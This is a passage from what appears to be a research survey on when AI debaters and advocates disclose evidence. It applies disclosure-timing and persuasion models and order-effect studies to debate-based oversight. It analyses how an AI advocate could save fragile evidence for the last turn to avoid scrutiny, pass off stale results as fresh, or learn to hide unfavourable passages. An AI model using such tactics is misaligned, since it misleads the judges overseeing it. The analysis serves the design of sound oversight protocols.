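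They also examined companies selling shares to the public for the first time in the US between 1983 and 2016. Each company chooses how long to leave between announcing the sale and the first day of trading, and the model predicts that good companies leave longer. The data fit this prediction when companies are judged by their returns over five years (403 companies). Over three years (529 companies), the test rejects equal timing but also rejects the exact ordering that the model predicts. Neither data set can show that the delay was deliberate, since bad senders might have received their opportunity later.

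The model applies to AI advocates more readily than the two models of managers, because its sender, like most debaters, is rewarded only at the end. The main results also hold when the deadline is random, and when the sender has only an imperfect idea of how the evidence will fare. They also hold for some rewards that do not rise in proportion to the final belief, *s*, but a good sender's Arrow–Pratt risk aversion must stay below 2/*s*. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used has a risk aversion of 1/*s*, so it meets this condition, and it also meets the corresponding condition for bad senders.

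The behavior changes more when the sender is rewarded for winning, which only requires the judge's final belief to clear a threshold. Bad senders still release evidence no earlier than good ones, provided that a later release always leaves the judge with less useful information. But if the judge's belief starts above the threshold, there is also an equilibrium in which no sender releases anything, because a sender who is already winning has no need to take the risk.

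The motive to wait comes from having a judge who investigates between rounds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters must give the source's web address for any evidence they highlight. They also answer the judge's questions, and they lose points under the judging criteria for misrepresenting evidence. In such a debate, the judge may question a first-round claim over several rounds but may have no chance to question one made in the last round. This is true whether or not the advocate has an opponent.

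The motive to wait disappears if late evidence is checked as thoroughly as early evidence. Software that compares a quotation with the text takes no longer in round three than in round one. Judging whether the quotation means what the advocate says can take much longer. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that a judge would decide the winner after three rounds. A judge who reads only the finished transcript can spend as long on the last round as on the first.

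The equilibrium also depends on the judge distrusting late evidence. If the judge gives late and early evidence the same credit, nothing offsets the advantage of avoiding scrutiny, and an advocate with unsound evidence should always save it for the last moment.

### Old evidence presented as fresh

Some questions, such as whether an online service is working, have answers that change, unlike the question in a story debate. Evidence about a changing fact loses value with age, and an advocate may gain by hiding how old it is.

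Kolb and Zhou model a state that switches at random from good to bad at rate *λ*₁ and from bad to good at rate *λ*₀. Neither the sender nor the receiver can observe it. At one random moment the sender privately obtains hard evidence of the state at that moment, which is the only evidence it ever gets. The sender may disclose it at any later time or never. At each moment the sender's payoff is the receiver's belief that the state is good, and the sender discounts future payoffs at rate *r*.

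#### With timestamps

If the evidence carries a verifiable date, then in the only equilibrium the advocate discloses good evidence immediately. Suppose a test at noon shows the service working. If the advocate shows the result at noon, the judge's belief that the service is working jumps to 1 and then declines, because the service may have failed since. If the advocate waits until two o'clock, the judge sees the noon timestamp and from then on believes what it would have believed after disclosure at noon, so the delay only lowers the judge's belief between noon and two.

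Bad evidence comes out after a predictable delay. A failed test does less harm as it ages, because the service may have recovered. In the long run the state is good a share *p** = *λ*₀/(*λ*₀ + *λ*₁) of the time, and bad evidence of age *a* leaves the judge's belief at

*p**·(1 − e^(−(*λ*₀ + *λ*₁)*a*)).

Silence also hurts the advocate, because the judge knows that the advocate would have shown a good result. The advocate discloses the failure as soon as the judge's belief after disclosure would be as high as it would be after silence. From then on, disclosure is better because it also stops the judge from drawing further bad conclusions from silence.

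Suppose the state switches at rate 1 in each direction, evidence arrives at rate 0.5 and the prior is ½. The delay is then about 1.16 units of time, slightly longer than the average time between switches. At that point both beliefs are 0.45. The delay does not depend on how patient the sender is. If the bad state is permanent, bad evidence never improves with age and the sender never discloses it.

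#### Without timestamps

If the judge cannot see the date, an advocate can hold good evidence for a while and present it as new. Suppose the judge expects immediate disclosure and therefore treats good evidence as fresh. Holding it for a short time *ε* costs the advocate (1 − *p*₀)*ε*, because the judge's belief stays near the prior *p*₀ instead of jumping to 1. In return, the belief after disclosure starts its decline later and is higher by about *λ*₁*ε*. This advantage shrinks over time as the state goes on switching, and the advocate discounts it as well, so its total value is *λ*₁*ε*/(*λ*₀ + *λ*₁ + *r*). Waiting therefore pays if

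*p*₀ > (*λ*₀ + *r*)/(*λ*₀ + *λ*₁ + *r*).

A prior counts as high when it satisfies this inequality. An advocate who is already widely trusted by the receiver loses little by staying silent, and a patient one cares more about the later gain. When the prior is above the cutoff, immediate disclosure from the start cannot be an equilibrium, so the receiver must allow for the chance that the advocate is withholding good evidence.

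Kolb and Zhou work out what happens next for a permanent bad state (*λ*₀ = 0). They find three phases:

- **Stockpiling.** The sender discloses nothing. The receiver expects this and draws no conclusion from silence, though its belief still falls because the state may have turned bad.
- **Purging.** A sender with good evidence discloses it at a random time, and the age of the evidence makes no difference. The rate of disclosure eventually climbs without limit, until no old evidence is left.
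- **Transparency.** The sender discloses good evidence as soon as it arrives.

Purging has to be gradual. If every sender with stored evidence released it at the same moment, the receiver would assume the evidence was of average age, and its belief would rise to a level below 1. A sender who waited an instant longer would appear to have new evidence and would raise the belief to nearly 1, so no sender would want to join the mass release.

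The sender goes through all three phases if the prior is above (*r* + *λ*₁/2)/(*r* + *λ*₁). If the prior is between that value and *r*/(*r* + *λ*₁), the sender skips stockpiling and starts with purging. At or below *r*/(*r* + *λ*₁), the sender is transparent from the beginning. When *r* equals *λ*₁, the two cutoffs are 0.75 and 0.5.

In one of the other equilibria, the sender releases the oldest evidence first, but undisclosed evidence still builds up and transparency never starts sooner than in the three-phase equilibrium.

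Missing timestamps also delay the disclosure of bad evidence when the bad state is temporary. Without a timestamp, the advocate cannot prove that a failure is old, so disclosing it always lowers the judge's belief at first. Kolb and Zhou examine equilibria in which the sender still discloses good evidence at once, and show that a sufficiently impatient sender will withhold bad evidence beyond any fixed date. In one such equilibrium the sender discloses bad evidence in periodic bursts, and in another the sender never discloses it.

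#### What a log of retrieval times can do

Verifiable timestamps showing when an advocate obtained its evidence can therefore speed up disclosure even without a rule about when to disclose. They prevent the advocate from passing off old good evidence as new, and they let it prove that bad evidence is old. The receiver is better off with timestamps than in the three-phase equilibrium. The advocate loses nothing on average, because a Bayesian receiver's beliefs are right on average whatever the advocate does.

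In AI protocols, this matters only when the facts can change during the exchange. An agent might argue that a codebase passes its tests while other agents are still editing it, or that a server is secure while its configuration is changing. The system running the protocol would have to record the time of each test, since a time that the advocate could alter would not establish when the test was run.

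The log has no such effect for stories and mathematics problems. Kolb and Zhou note that if the state never changes, their sender discloses good evidence at once and never discloses bad evidence, with or without timestamps. Their model also limits the sender to one piece of evidence, whereas an agent that can run a test again can replace an old result with a new one. They show that, without timestamps, the sender can still delay disclosure when several pieces arrive, at least if the bad state is permanent. They only conjecture that, with timestamps, the sender would still disclose good evidence immediately in that case.

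### When only the final verdict pays

Except for Gratton and colleagues' sender, the senders in these models collect a payoff throughout, so they lose some of it by waiting. If an advocate's reward comes only at the end, as in most debates, the other three motives change in different ways.

*Outside news.* Bob no longer loses 0.1 for each round he stays silent, so he has no reason to show even an excellent report before the last tool result arrives. The model then predicts far more delay than it does for companies.

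Waiting to get a more favorable reading stops working if nobody has a reason to speak in period one. In the example, late evidence was read more favorably because a manager with something good to show would have shown it in period one. Without that expectation, lateness carries no information, and the estimate of the other piece of evidence falls from 0.37 back to 0.33. An advocate may still wait in the hope of finding something better.

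*Old evidence.* Timestamps remove the advocate's gain from waiting but give it no reason to disclose early, because good evidence leaves the judge with the same final belief whenever the advocate shows it. Without timestamps, if the judge treats new disclosures as fresh evidence, the advocate does best to wait until the final turn.

An uncertain ending can restore some of the pressure. Suppose an exchange may stop at any moment, with a constant chance *r* per unit of time, and the advocate's reward is the judge's belief when it stops. The advocate's expected reward is then the judge's belief averaged over time, with a weight proportional to e^(−*rt*) on the moment *t* units away. Apart from a constant factor, this is the payoff in Kolb and Zhou's model, with the chance of stopping in place of impatience, so their results apply to an advocate rewarded only at the end. If the bad state is permanent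 and the exchange is three times as likely to stop at any moment as the state is to turn bad, an advocate without timestamps discloses good evidence immediately for any prior up to 0.75.

The equivalence holds only if the stopping time does not depend on what the judge believes. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge decided when to stop, and a judge is more likely to stop when confident. An advocate can therefore influence both when the exchange ends and what the judge believes at that point.

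## When a debater gains by waiting for the last word

A debater has a reason to wait that a lone advocate lacks, because an opponent can reply to every turn except the debater's last. Whether the debater gains by saving evidence for that turn depends on how the judge interprets late evidence and on how the debater's reward rises with the judge's final belief.

### An illustration with robust and fragile facts

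In this example, which uses invented numbers, Bob has one fact that supports his answer, and it is equally likely to be robust or fragile. A judge who knew which it was would put the probability that Bob's answer is correct at 0.9 for a robust fact and 0.4 for a fragile one. Bob can show the fact early, while Alice still has a turn, or in his own final turn. If Alice has a turn after he shows it, she exposes a fragile fact with probability 0.8 but cannot discredit a robust one. Bob knows which kind he has. The judge does not, but knows that Bob has had the fact from the start.

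If every debater in Bob's position waits, a Bayesian judge learns nothing from the lateness and ends with a belief of 0.65, the average of 0.9 and 0.4. If every debater instead shows the fact early, all the robust facts survive Alice's reply, but only a fifth of the fragile ones do. Five out of six surviving facts are therefore robust, and the judge's belief when a fact survives is about 0.82.

Suppose Bob's reward equals the judge's final belief and debaters have so far always waited. If Bob's fact is fragile, he cannot gain by going early. Even if the judge took every surviving fact to be robust, Bob would average 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.65 he averages by waiting. The judge can therefore conclude that anyone who goes early has a robust fact, which makes going early attractive to debaters who have one.

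Once only debaters with fragile facts disclose late, the belief after a late disclosure drops to 0.4. A debater with a fragile fact then prefers to disclose early and risk being caught by Alice, who misses one fragile fact in five. If everyone discloses early, he averages about 0.48. All the facts therefore come out early, by the same kind of reasoning that leads sellers who would otherwise stay silent to disclose in Milgrom's model.

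A weaker opponent reduces the incentive to disclose early. If Alice exposed only one fragile fact in five, the belief in a fact that survived her reply would be 0.68, hardly more than the 0.65 from waiting.

The argument also depends on the judge knowing that Bob could have spoken sooner. Suppose some debaters find their fact, fragile or not, only in the final turn. Late facts then include fragile facts that debaters held back and facts of both kinds that they had just found. If at least a quarter of debaters find their fact this late, the judge's belief after a late disclosure is at least 0.5, and every debater who has a fragile fact early does best to hold it back. Gratton and colleagues' bad senders also hide among late arrivals, but to avoid public scrutiny rather than an opponent.

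### When the judge ignores timing

A naive judge would believe Bob's answer with probability 0.9 if Bob showed a robust fact, regardless of when he showed it. With a fragile fact, the probability would also be 0.9 if he showed it in the final turn, but only 0.5 on average if he showed it early. Bob therefore gains the most by delaying fragile facts.

A more careful judge might credit a fact for surviving a reply but still not ask why Bob waited. This judge would assign a probability of 0.82 after an early fact that survived and 0.65 after any late one. Debaters with robust facts would go early, those with fragile facts would wait, and this pattern would persist. The judge would keep assigning 0.65 after late facts, when the correct figure was 0.4.

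Misleading replies can give a debater with a robust fact a reason to wait too. Suppose Alice discredits one robust fact in five, and a naive judge's belief in Bob's answer then drops to 0.4. Bob would average 0.8 by showing his robust fact early and get 0.9 by waiting. If the judge were instead Bayesian and knew how often replies mislead, the judge's belief would drop only to 0.5 after a successful attack and would be 0.8 after an unsuccessful one. Bob would then average 0.74 by showing the fact early, more than the 0.65 he would get if everyone waited. Alice's reply helps a debater with a robust fact as long as she discredits fragile facts more often than robust ones and the judge gives the reply its proper weight.

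### How the final reward changes the choice

Now suppose Bob is rewarded only for winning, and he wins if the judge's final belief is above 0.5. If all debaters wait, the belief is 0.65 and Bob wins with either kind of fact. A robust fact no longer gives him a reason to disclose early, because he already wins by waiting. Late disclosure by everyone can therefore persist, even with a Bayesian judge.

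Early disclosure by everyone can also persist. If the judge expects it and treats a late fact as fragile, a debater who waits loses. By disclosing early, a debater with a robust fact wins, and one with a fragile fact wins a fifth of the time, so neither has a reason to wait. Which pattern holds depends on what the judge expects. The judge picks the right answer 65% of the time if everyone waits and 73% of the time if everyone discloses early.

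Bob may not know which kind of fact he has. A language model could find a helpful passage without being able to tell whether its opponent has a good answer to it. His timing then carries no information about the fact, so the judge ends at 0.65 if he discloses it late. If he discloses it early, the judge ends at 0.82 with probability 0.6 and at 0.4 with probability 0.4.

| Bob's reward | Average if he waits | Average if he shows the fact early |
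|---|---|---|
| The judge's final belief | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 1 | 0.60 |

The first row is a tie because Alice's reply spreads out a Bayesian judge's belief without changing its average. The logarithmic score penalises that spread, since a fall from 0.65 to 0.4 lowers the score more than a rise from 0.65 to 0.82 raises it. When the reward is for winning, Alice's reply can only hurt Bob, because he is already ahead and it could make him lose.

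When only winning counts, a debater who is behind shows his evidence early instead of waiting. If only one fact in ten were robust, a late fact would leave the judge at 0.45 and Bob would lose. If he showed the fact early, there would be a 28% chance that it survived the reply and the judge ended at 0.58. Under the logarithmic score, he would still prefer to wait.

Bob's knowledge matters most under the logarithmic score. If he knows that his fact is robust, he gains by disclosing it early, and the argument that all the facts will be disclosed early holds as it did when the reward was the final belief. He waits if he does not know whether his fact is robust.

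A reward may also be closer to one of these forms than it looks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a debater's share of eight judge votes as the reward. That share tracks the judge's belief if a judge who gives Bob a probability of 0.65 votes for him about five times out of eight. If such a judge votes for him all eight times, the reward is in effect win-or-lose.

### Theories in which debaters commit in advance

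Most general results about the order of speaking come from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics. In these models, a sender chooses an experiment, such as a forensic test or a clinical trial, before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the judge sees the result whatever it is. Su and Subramanian (2022) emphasise in *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* that this advance commitment separates Bayesian persuasion from other theories of strategic communication.

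A courtroom example shows why the last word matters in these models. A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor working alone can design an investigation that clears the defendant in 40% of cases and leaves the judge's estimate of guilt at exactly 0.5 in the rest. The judge then convicts in 60% of cases, twice the share of guilty defendants.

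Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, adds a defence attorney who speaks after the prosecutor and can order a further test. Suppose the prosecutor has brought the judge's belief in guilt to 0.6. The attorney can choose a test that proves guilt one time in five and otherwise lowers the belief to 0.5, where the judge acquits because, in equilibrium, ties have to be settled in favour of the last speaker. The prosecutor would win only a fifth of the cases that reached 0.6. His best plan is to reveal the truth at the outset, which convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and leaves the attorney nothing to add.

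Wu proves that a "silent equilibrium" of this kind always exists, in which at most one sender reveals anything. Each sender discloses what later senders would otherwise have disclosed, so the last speaker influences the outcome without using the last turn. When two senders have exactly opposed interests, there is always an equilibrium with full revelation.

Li and Norman (2021) independently identified the silent equilibrium in *Sequential persuasion* and used it to compare protocols. They found that sequential persuasion never produces a more informative equilibrium than simultaneous persuasion. Senders who move at the same time can each add any information they like to the final result, but when they take turns, only the last can be sure of doing so, because later senders may respond to an earlier disclosure by revealing more.

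The comparison excludes exact ties in the senders' preferences and equilibria in which simultaneous senders randomise. With more than two possible states, the two procedures may reveal different things, so that neither is more informative. With two states, as when one of two answers must be right, the simultaneous procedure is always at least as informative, and the last speaker prefers taking turns.

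Extra rounds also achieve very little in this theory. Li and Norman show that every sender except the first can be limited to its last move without changing the outcome. They consider two reasons why a sender might spread its disclosures over several turns:

- It may want to hide something until opponents can no longer respond. In equilibrium, the opponents already expect the later disclosure and act accordingly, so the delay gains nothing.
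- It may want to see what others reveal first. It can do this just as well by saying everything in its last turn.

The first sender can benefit from a second move only when there are more than two states. If debaters met the model's assumptions, a four-round debate between two answers would therefore have the same outcome as a debate with one turn each.

### Opposed debaters and the shape of the reward

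Competition has an especially strong effect when one sender's gain is always the other's loss. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies senders who choose their experiments simultaneously. Any sender can reveal the truth on its own, so each can guarantee itself the payoff from full revelation. Because the payoffs sum to a constant, no sender can get more than that on average.

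If the judge remained uncertain, one sender would do better than under full revelation at some of the judge's possible beliefs and worse at others. At least one sender could then use a more extreme test to lead the judge more often to the beliefs that favour that sender. With two possible states, the judge therefore learns the truth in every equilibrium, unless the senders don't care at all how much information the judge gets.

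This exception covers debaters rewarded according to the judge's final belief. No experiment can change a Bayesian judge's average belief, so debaters who commit in advance are indifferent between revealing everything and revealing nothing. If debaters are instead rewarded for winning, the theory predicts that they will reveal everything.

The logarithmic score does not fit the theorem, because the two debaters' scores do not add to a constant. At even odds each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. When the judge gives one side a probability of 0.9, the scores are −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. Debaters who had to commit before knowing the facts would both want to leave the judge uninformed, since any test would lower their average scores. If they took turns, neither would reveal anything.

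These predictions differ greatly from those for informed debaters in the illustration. Under the logarithmic score, a debater with a robust fact wants to show it early, but a debater who commits in advance wants no test. When only winning counts, late disclosure can persist in the illustration, but the persuasion models predict full revelation.

Part of the difference is that Alice can test Bob's fact only after he has shown it, whereas a sender in the persuasion models can choose such a test at any time. At 0.65 she is certain to lose, so she would test the fact before Bob's final turn if he had shown it by then.

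### What AI debaters lack

Advance commitment is the assumption that AI debaters most clearly violate. A debater that has read the story knows what its passages say before choosing which to quote, and it can leave out any that hurt its side.

A trained model lacks real commitment, even though its way of choosing what to disclose is fixed before a particular debate begins. Training rewards the model for what it disclosed in each debate, given the facts of that debate, so if hiding an unfavourable passage wins more often, the model becomes more likely to hide such passages. A sender with real commitment would have to publish them even when this made it lose the debate.

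Su and Subramanian point out that commitments are usually carried out through experiments that a third party can run or supervise. An oversight protocol could do the same for some kinds of evidence. A debater could propose a test of a program before knowing the result, and the protocol could run the test and show the judge the output, whatever it was. This works only if the debater cannot run the test privately first, and it doesn't help with passages the debater has already read.

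The persuasion models also assume that a sender can reveal as much as it likes in a single turn. Li and Norman's conclusion about extra rounds depends on this assumption, and they note that earlier work justified repeated replies by pointing to limits on how much a sender can say at once. A debater who can quote only 250 characters per turn faces such a limit. Ravindran and Cui show that adding an opponent can reduce the information the judge receives if the senders can choose only from a very limited set of experiments.

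Limited room also makes it harder for Alice to answer Bob's evidence in advance. If he has three sentences as useful as the one about the unopened report and she has room to answer only two, he can wait to see which two she chooses and finish with the one she left out.

### Hiding facts that everyone knows

In other models, senders make no advance commitment and can hide hard evidence. Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, consider experts who all know the same facts. In the simplest version, the facts are ordered, and each expert chooses how many to disclose, starting from the first. The decision maker learns everything disclosed by the expert who goes furthest. The decision maker always wants more disclosure, but the experts may not.

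If two experts report simultaneously, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, but only because neither expert can change the outcome once the other reveals everything. Hu and Sobel therefore discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and repeat the process with those that remain. When no expert is indifferent between two levels, only the equilibrium the experts like best survives, which is the one with the least disclosure.

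They give an example with five levels of disclosure, where 5 means everything:

| | Preferred levels, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 |
| Expert 2 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |

If the experts report simultaneously, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, although both rank it fourth. At every lower level of disclosure, at least one of them would rather reveal more.

This result can fail when the experts take turns. Suppose Expert 1 speaks first and Expert 2 has the last word. Expert 1 would like to disclose level 2, but Expert 2 would then go on to level 3, which Expert 1 likes least. If Expert 1 disclosed level 4, Expert 2 would reveal everything. Expert 1 therefore stays at level 1, and Expert 2 chooses to disclose nothing more. Expert 1 would like the decision maker to have more facts, but withholds them solely because of what Expert 2 would say next.

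The decision maker can restore full disclosure by consulting Expert 1, then Expert 2, then Expert 1 again, and by promising to stop if Expert 2 brings the total to level 3. Expert 2 will then end the consultation at level 3 whenever Expert 1 opens at level 3 or lower. To avoid that outcome, Expert 1 has to open at level 4 or higher, which leads to full disclosure.

In the published version, *Getting Permission* (Hu and Sobel, 2022), the experts support projects instead of disclosing facts, but the mathematics is much the same. A well-designed sequence of consultations does as well as simultaneous consultation, but no better. It requires the decision maker to commit to rules about whom to consult and when to stop. Building this commitment into an oversight protocol is much easier than getting a debater to commit to publishing bad news.

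The assumption of shared facts suits debates about a story that both sides have read. The assumed preferences fit debate less well, because the experts are not simply on opposite sides. A debater who is losing because of a partial disclosure wants to reveal the rest, and in Hu and Sobel's simplest model it could do so in one step. The last word would then be harmless, because the first speaker could give the judge all the facts. A debater cannot do this if its turns are too short or if the other side holds evidence it has never seen.

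### When there is time for only two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) model a debate in which the listener has time for only two arguments in total. The question has five aspects, each of which supports one side or the other, and the right answer is the one that most aspects support. Both debaters know all five. They cannot lie, and they can raise only aspects that favour their own side. The listener wants a rule for deciding who wins.

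There are 32 possible combinations of aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein work out the smallest number in which the listener must reach the wrong answer:

| Procedure | Fewest mistakes |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two arguments | 4 |
| Both present one argument simultaneously | 5 |
| One presents an argument, then the other replies | 3 |

Here, taking turns is better than speaking simultaneously, the reverse of Li and Norman's ranking. The reply helps because the listener limits which replies can win. Under the best rule, if the first debater raises aspect 1, the second wins only by showing that aspect 2 favors him. Raising aspect 3 is not enough, even though all the aspects matter equally. A debater who answers with aspect 3 has in effect admitted that aspect 2 is against him, so the listener also learns about an aspect he did not raise.

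People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that education had declined in Bangkok, and the student could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a separate group of 62 students chose Brussels.

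However, ordinary judges are unlikely to use the best rule. The listener does not have to commit to it, since it is also an equilibrium when the listener simply tries to be right, but other equilibria are worse. In a more natural equilibrium, each debater raises the first suitable aspect on the list, and the listener makes seven mistakes. The listener also makes seven under a simple rule that an answer must come from the same region as the argument it answers.

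Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no mistakes, if the first debater may make claims without proving them. He names three aspects that he says support him, and the second debater wins only by proving that one of them does not. The first debater can name three true ones if he is right overall, but otherwise any list he gives must contain a false claim, which his opponent can expose. The second debater's final turn can decide the debate, but he can use it only to refute something already said.

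All these results assume that an argument's truth is certain once a debater presents it. No aspect is fragile in the way Bob's fact is, so no debater gains by denying the opponent a reply. The model supports letting one side answer the other when time is short, but it cannot show whether a debater would save weak evidence for that answer.

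## How judges weigh early and late evidence

Neither the Bayesian judge nor the naive judge in the earlier examples gives evidence extra weight merely because it came first or last, but real judges often do. If late evidence counts for more, Bob should save even a robust fact for his final turn, but waiting reduces the fact's weight if the judge favors early evidence.

*Learning about causal relations that change over time* explains that a primacy effect occurs when early information influences people's final judgment more than later information. A recency effect is the reverse. In a well-known example of primacy, people think better of someone whose description lists good traits before bad ones than of someone described in the opposite order.

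Anchoring is one possible cause of such effects. People who anchor start from an initial value and adjust it, usually by too little. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) trace the idea to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. A judge who anchors on the first argument will show primacy, but one who anchors on their current belief can show recency, as in the model described next.

A debater who saves evidence for the final turn makes the judge read it later and prevents the opponent from replying to it. Most of the experiments below change only the order, so they measure only the first of these effects.

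### The belief-adjustment model

In the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the model's central hypothesis in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*: the more strongly a person believes something, the more the same piece of disconfirming evidence lowers that belief.

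Let *S* be the judge's current belief in Bob's answer, between 0 and 1. An item that supports Bob with strength *a* raises the belief to

*S* + *β*(1 − *S*)*a*,

and an item that counts against him with strength *b* lowers it to

*S* − *αSb*.

The constants *α* and *β* set how sensitive the judge is to unfavourable and favourable evidence, respectively. Suppose both are 1, the judge starts at 0.5, and Bob and Alice each have one item of strength 0.6. If Bob's item comes first, the judge's belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If Alice's comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The judge sees the same two items in both cases, but the debater who presents last ends up ahead.

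The gap between the two orders is *αβab*, whatever the judge believed at the start. The gap grows with the strength of each item. If both items support the same side, the order makes no difference.

These formulas describe a judge who updates after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions change with the procedure and the material:

- When people give a judgment after each item and there are only a few items, mixed evidence produces recency.
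- When people give one judgment at the end, simple items produce primacy, because the first item serves as the anchor for all the rest. Complex items still produce recency, because people tend to update as they read.
- In a long series, people become less responsive to new items, which pushes the result towards primacy.

A debate is designed to produce mixed evidence, and its turns are complex. The model therefore predicts that the judge of a short debate will give more weight to late evidence, whether the judge reports a belief on every turn, as Michael and colleagues required, or only at the end. In a very long debate, the judge might give more weight to early evidence instead.

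Experiments support the prediction about conflicting items, though not for all participants. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that later items had more influence when the evidence was inconsistent, and that this recency effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. The effect persisted after participants were trained to help them understand the task. In a more recent experiment by Sarnoff, only about a third of participants were sensitive to order, and those participants overreacted to signals that conflicted with earlier ones.

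Hastie and Park, whose work Bond and colleagues summarise, made the opposite prediction for judges who update as they go. They argued that people who form a judgment while the information arrives tend to give more weight to early evidence (primacy), while those who judge from memory tend to give more weight to late evidence (recency). Researchers therefore need to measure the direction of the effect in a new setting.

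### The order of evidence in criminal cases

Criminal trials resemble debate in that two sides present conflicting evidence to someone who was not there. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found recency effects, meaning that later evidence had more influence. In one, by Costabile and Klein, jurors were more likely to return a guilty verdict when they heard incriminating evidence late, even though they had been told to withhold judgment until the end. Costabile and Klein's explanation was that people recall recent evidence more easily when they decide.

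Bessis and colleagues took their human data from an experiment in Poland with 120 participants, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal training. The participants read simplified versions of six real criminal cases. Each case had one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, and the experimenters varied which came first. Across 715 final ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), participants rated guilt higher when the incriminating block came last.

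The Polish experiment also varied whether participants had to rate guilt after the first block. Earlier studies with advertisements had found that an intermediate rating makes the next one more extreme. People who had just rated something negative, for instance, rated a positive item more highly than people who had not. If debate judges behave the same way, asking them for probabilities after every turn would increase the advantage of speaking last.

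A provisional verdict may also have the opposite effect, because a judge who has already taken a position in public may be harder to sway with unexpected late evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* mentions an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final one.

How far these results apply to AI debate depends partly on their cause. If judges give later evidence more weight because they remember it better, the effect should weaken when they can reread the transcript, as they usually can in written debates. If the effect comes from the contrast between a new item and the judge's current belief, rereading may not reduce it much.

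### People judging detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one written debate between two language models about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and received a bonus for choosing correctly.

In each six-turn debate, both sides first set out facts that favoured their case, then made their accusations, then gave rebuttals. Liu and colleagues made 64 variants of four ordinary debates, in which one side used a manipulative style: anchoring, fallacious reasoning, needless jargon or extra length. The manipulating side was right in some variants and wrong in others.

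Across the four styles, manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but only 74 people judged those debates, and the result was not statistically significant (interval −2.4 to 20.4). The corpus also favoured finding an effect, because Liu and colleagues kept a variant only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulating side and moved none away.

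The anchoring debaters picked a fact from their own opening and kept returning to it as the standard against which the judge should measure everything else. They disclosed nothing earlier than the other debaters, because the openings were identical in every version of a story and the rebuttals could not introduce new evidence. The experiment therefore does not test the effect of delaying evidence. At most, it suggests that early disclosure helps a debater by letting them build the rest of the debate around a fact.

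#### Did speaking first help?

Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for the first speaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the four unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Each story ran in only one speaking order, so the apparently strong evidence of primacy could instead reflect differences between the stories. The side with the right answer spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where it spoke first were easier to solve, the figures would look the same without any effect of order. Accuracy did vary widely between stories, from 29% to 72% among the judges who explained their verdicts.

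The result is similar if we count all votes for the first speaker, whether or not that speaker was right. Among judges who explained their decisions, about 72%, 66%, 71% and 49% sided with the first speaker in the four stories. A majority in three of four stories is weak evidence that speaking first helps, because each story may have had one side that was easier to argue. Running every story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

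The side with the last word won only 29% of the 72 verdicts on unmanipulated debates. This result counts somewhat against a strong recency effect in people who read debates, though the judges did not have to rely on memory. They had to open the turns in sequence but could go back to earlier ones.

### When the second debater sees more

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that a language-model judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. The study compared sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. Four models served as debaters, with three turns of about 200 words per debater, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study measured who won and not whether the judge was right.

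In the sequential debates, each of the six pairings of models produced 290 verdicts. With no bias, the second debater would have won about 145 of them. It won significantly more than that in every pairing except o3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The second debater spoke last and could answer all three of its opponent's arguments, whereas the first debater could answer only two. Carro and colleagues could not show the judge the same sequential debate with the speakers reversed, because the second debater's replies would have come before the arguments they answered. Their result does not show how much of the second debater's advantage came from the extra reply and how much came from the judge reading that side last.

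The choice of sides may also have contributed. The first debater chose its side after reading a description of a fictional judge whose views conflicted with the model's beliefs. Models often chose the side they expected this judge to like, which left the second debater with the side the first one believed. But the real judge did not have this persona. Carro and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that models are less persuasive when they argue against their own beliefs, so many first debaters may have put themselves at a disadvantage. Letting each model open once would not remove this problem, because the model that opened also chose its side.

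The judge's own preferences could also have helped the second debater. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, the judge chose the same answer about 86% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge usually shared the debaters' beliefs, the second debater would often have had the easier side.

For the simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues could show the judge each exchange in both orders and average the results. The strongest debater, o3, led by a similar margin in both formats, but the format mattered more for the weakest debaters. GPT-4o's Elo rating, which estimates a debater's strength from its wins and losses, was −60 in sequential debates and −35 in simultaneous ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from −54 to −88, so the two models swapped the bottom two places. A model trained on the outcomes of one format may therefore learn habits that work less well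 in the other.

### Evidence inside a single prompt

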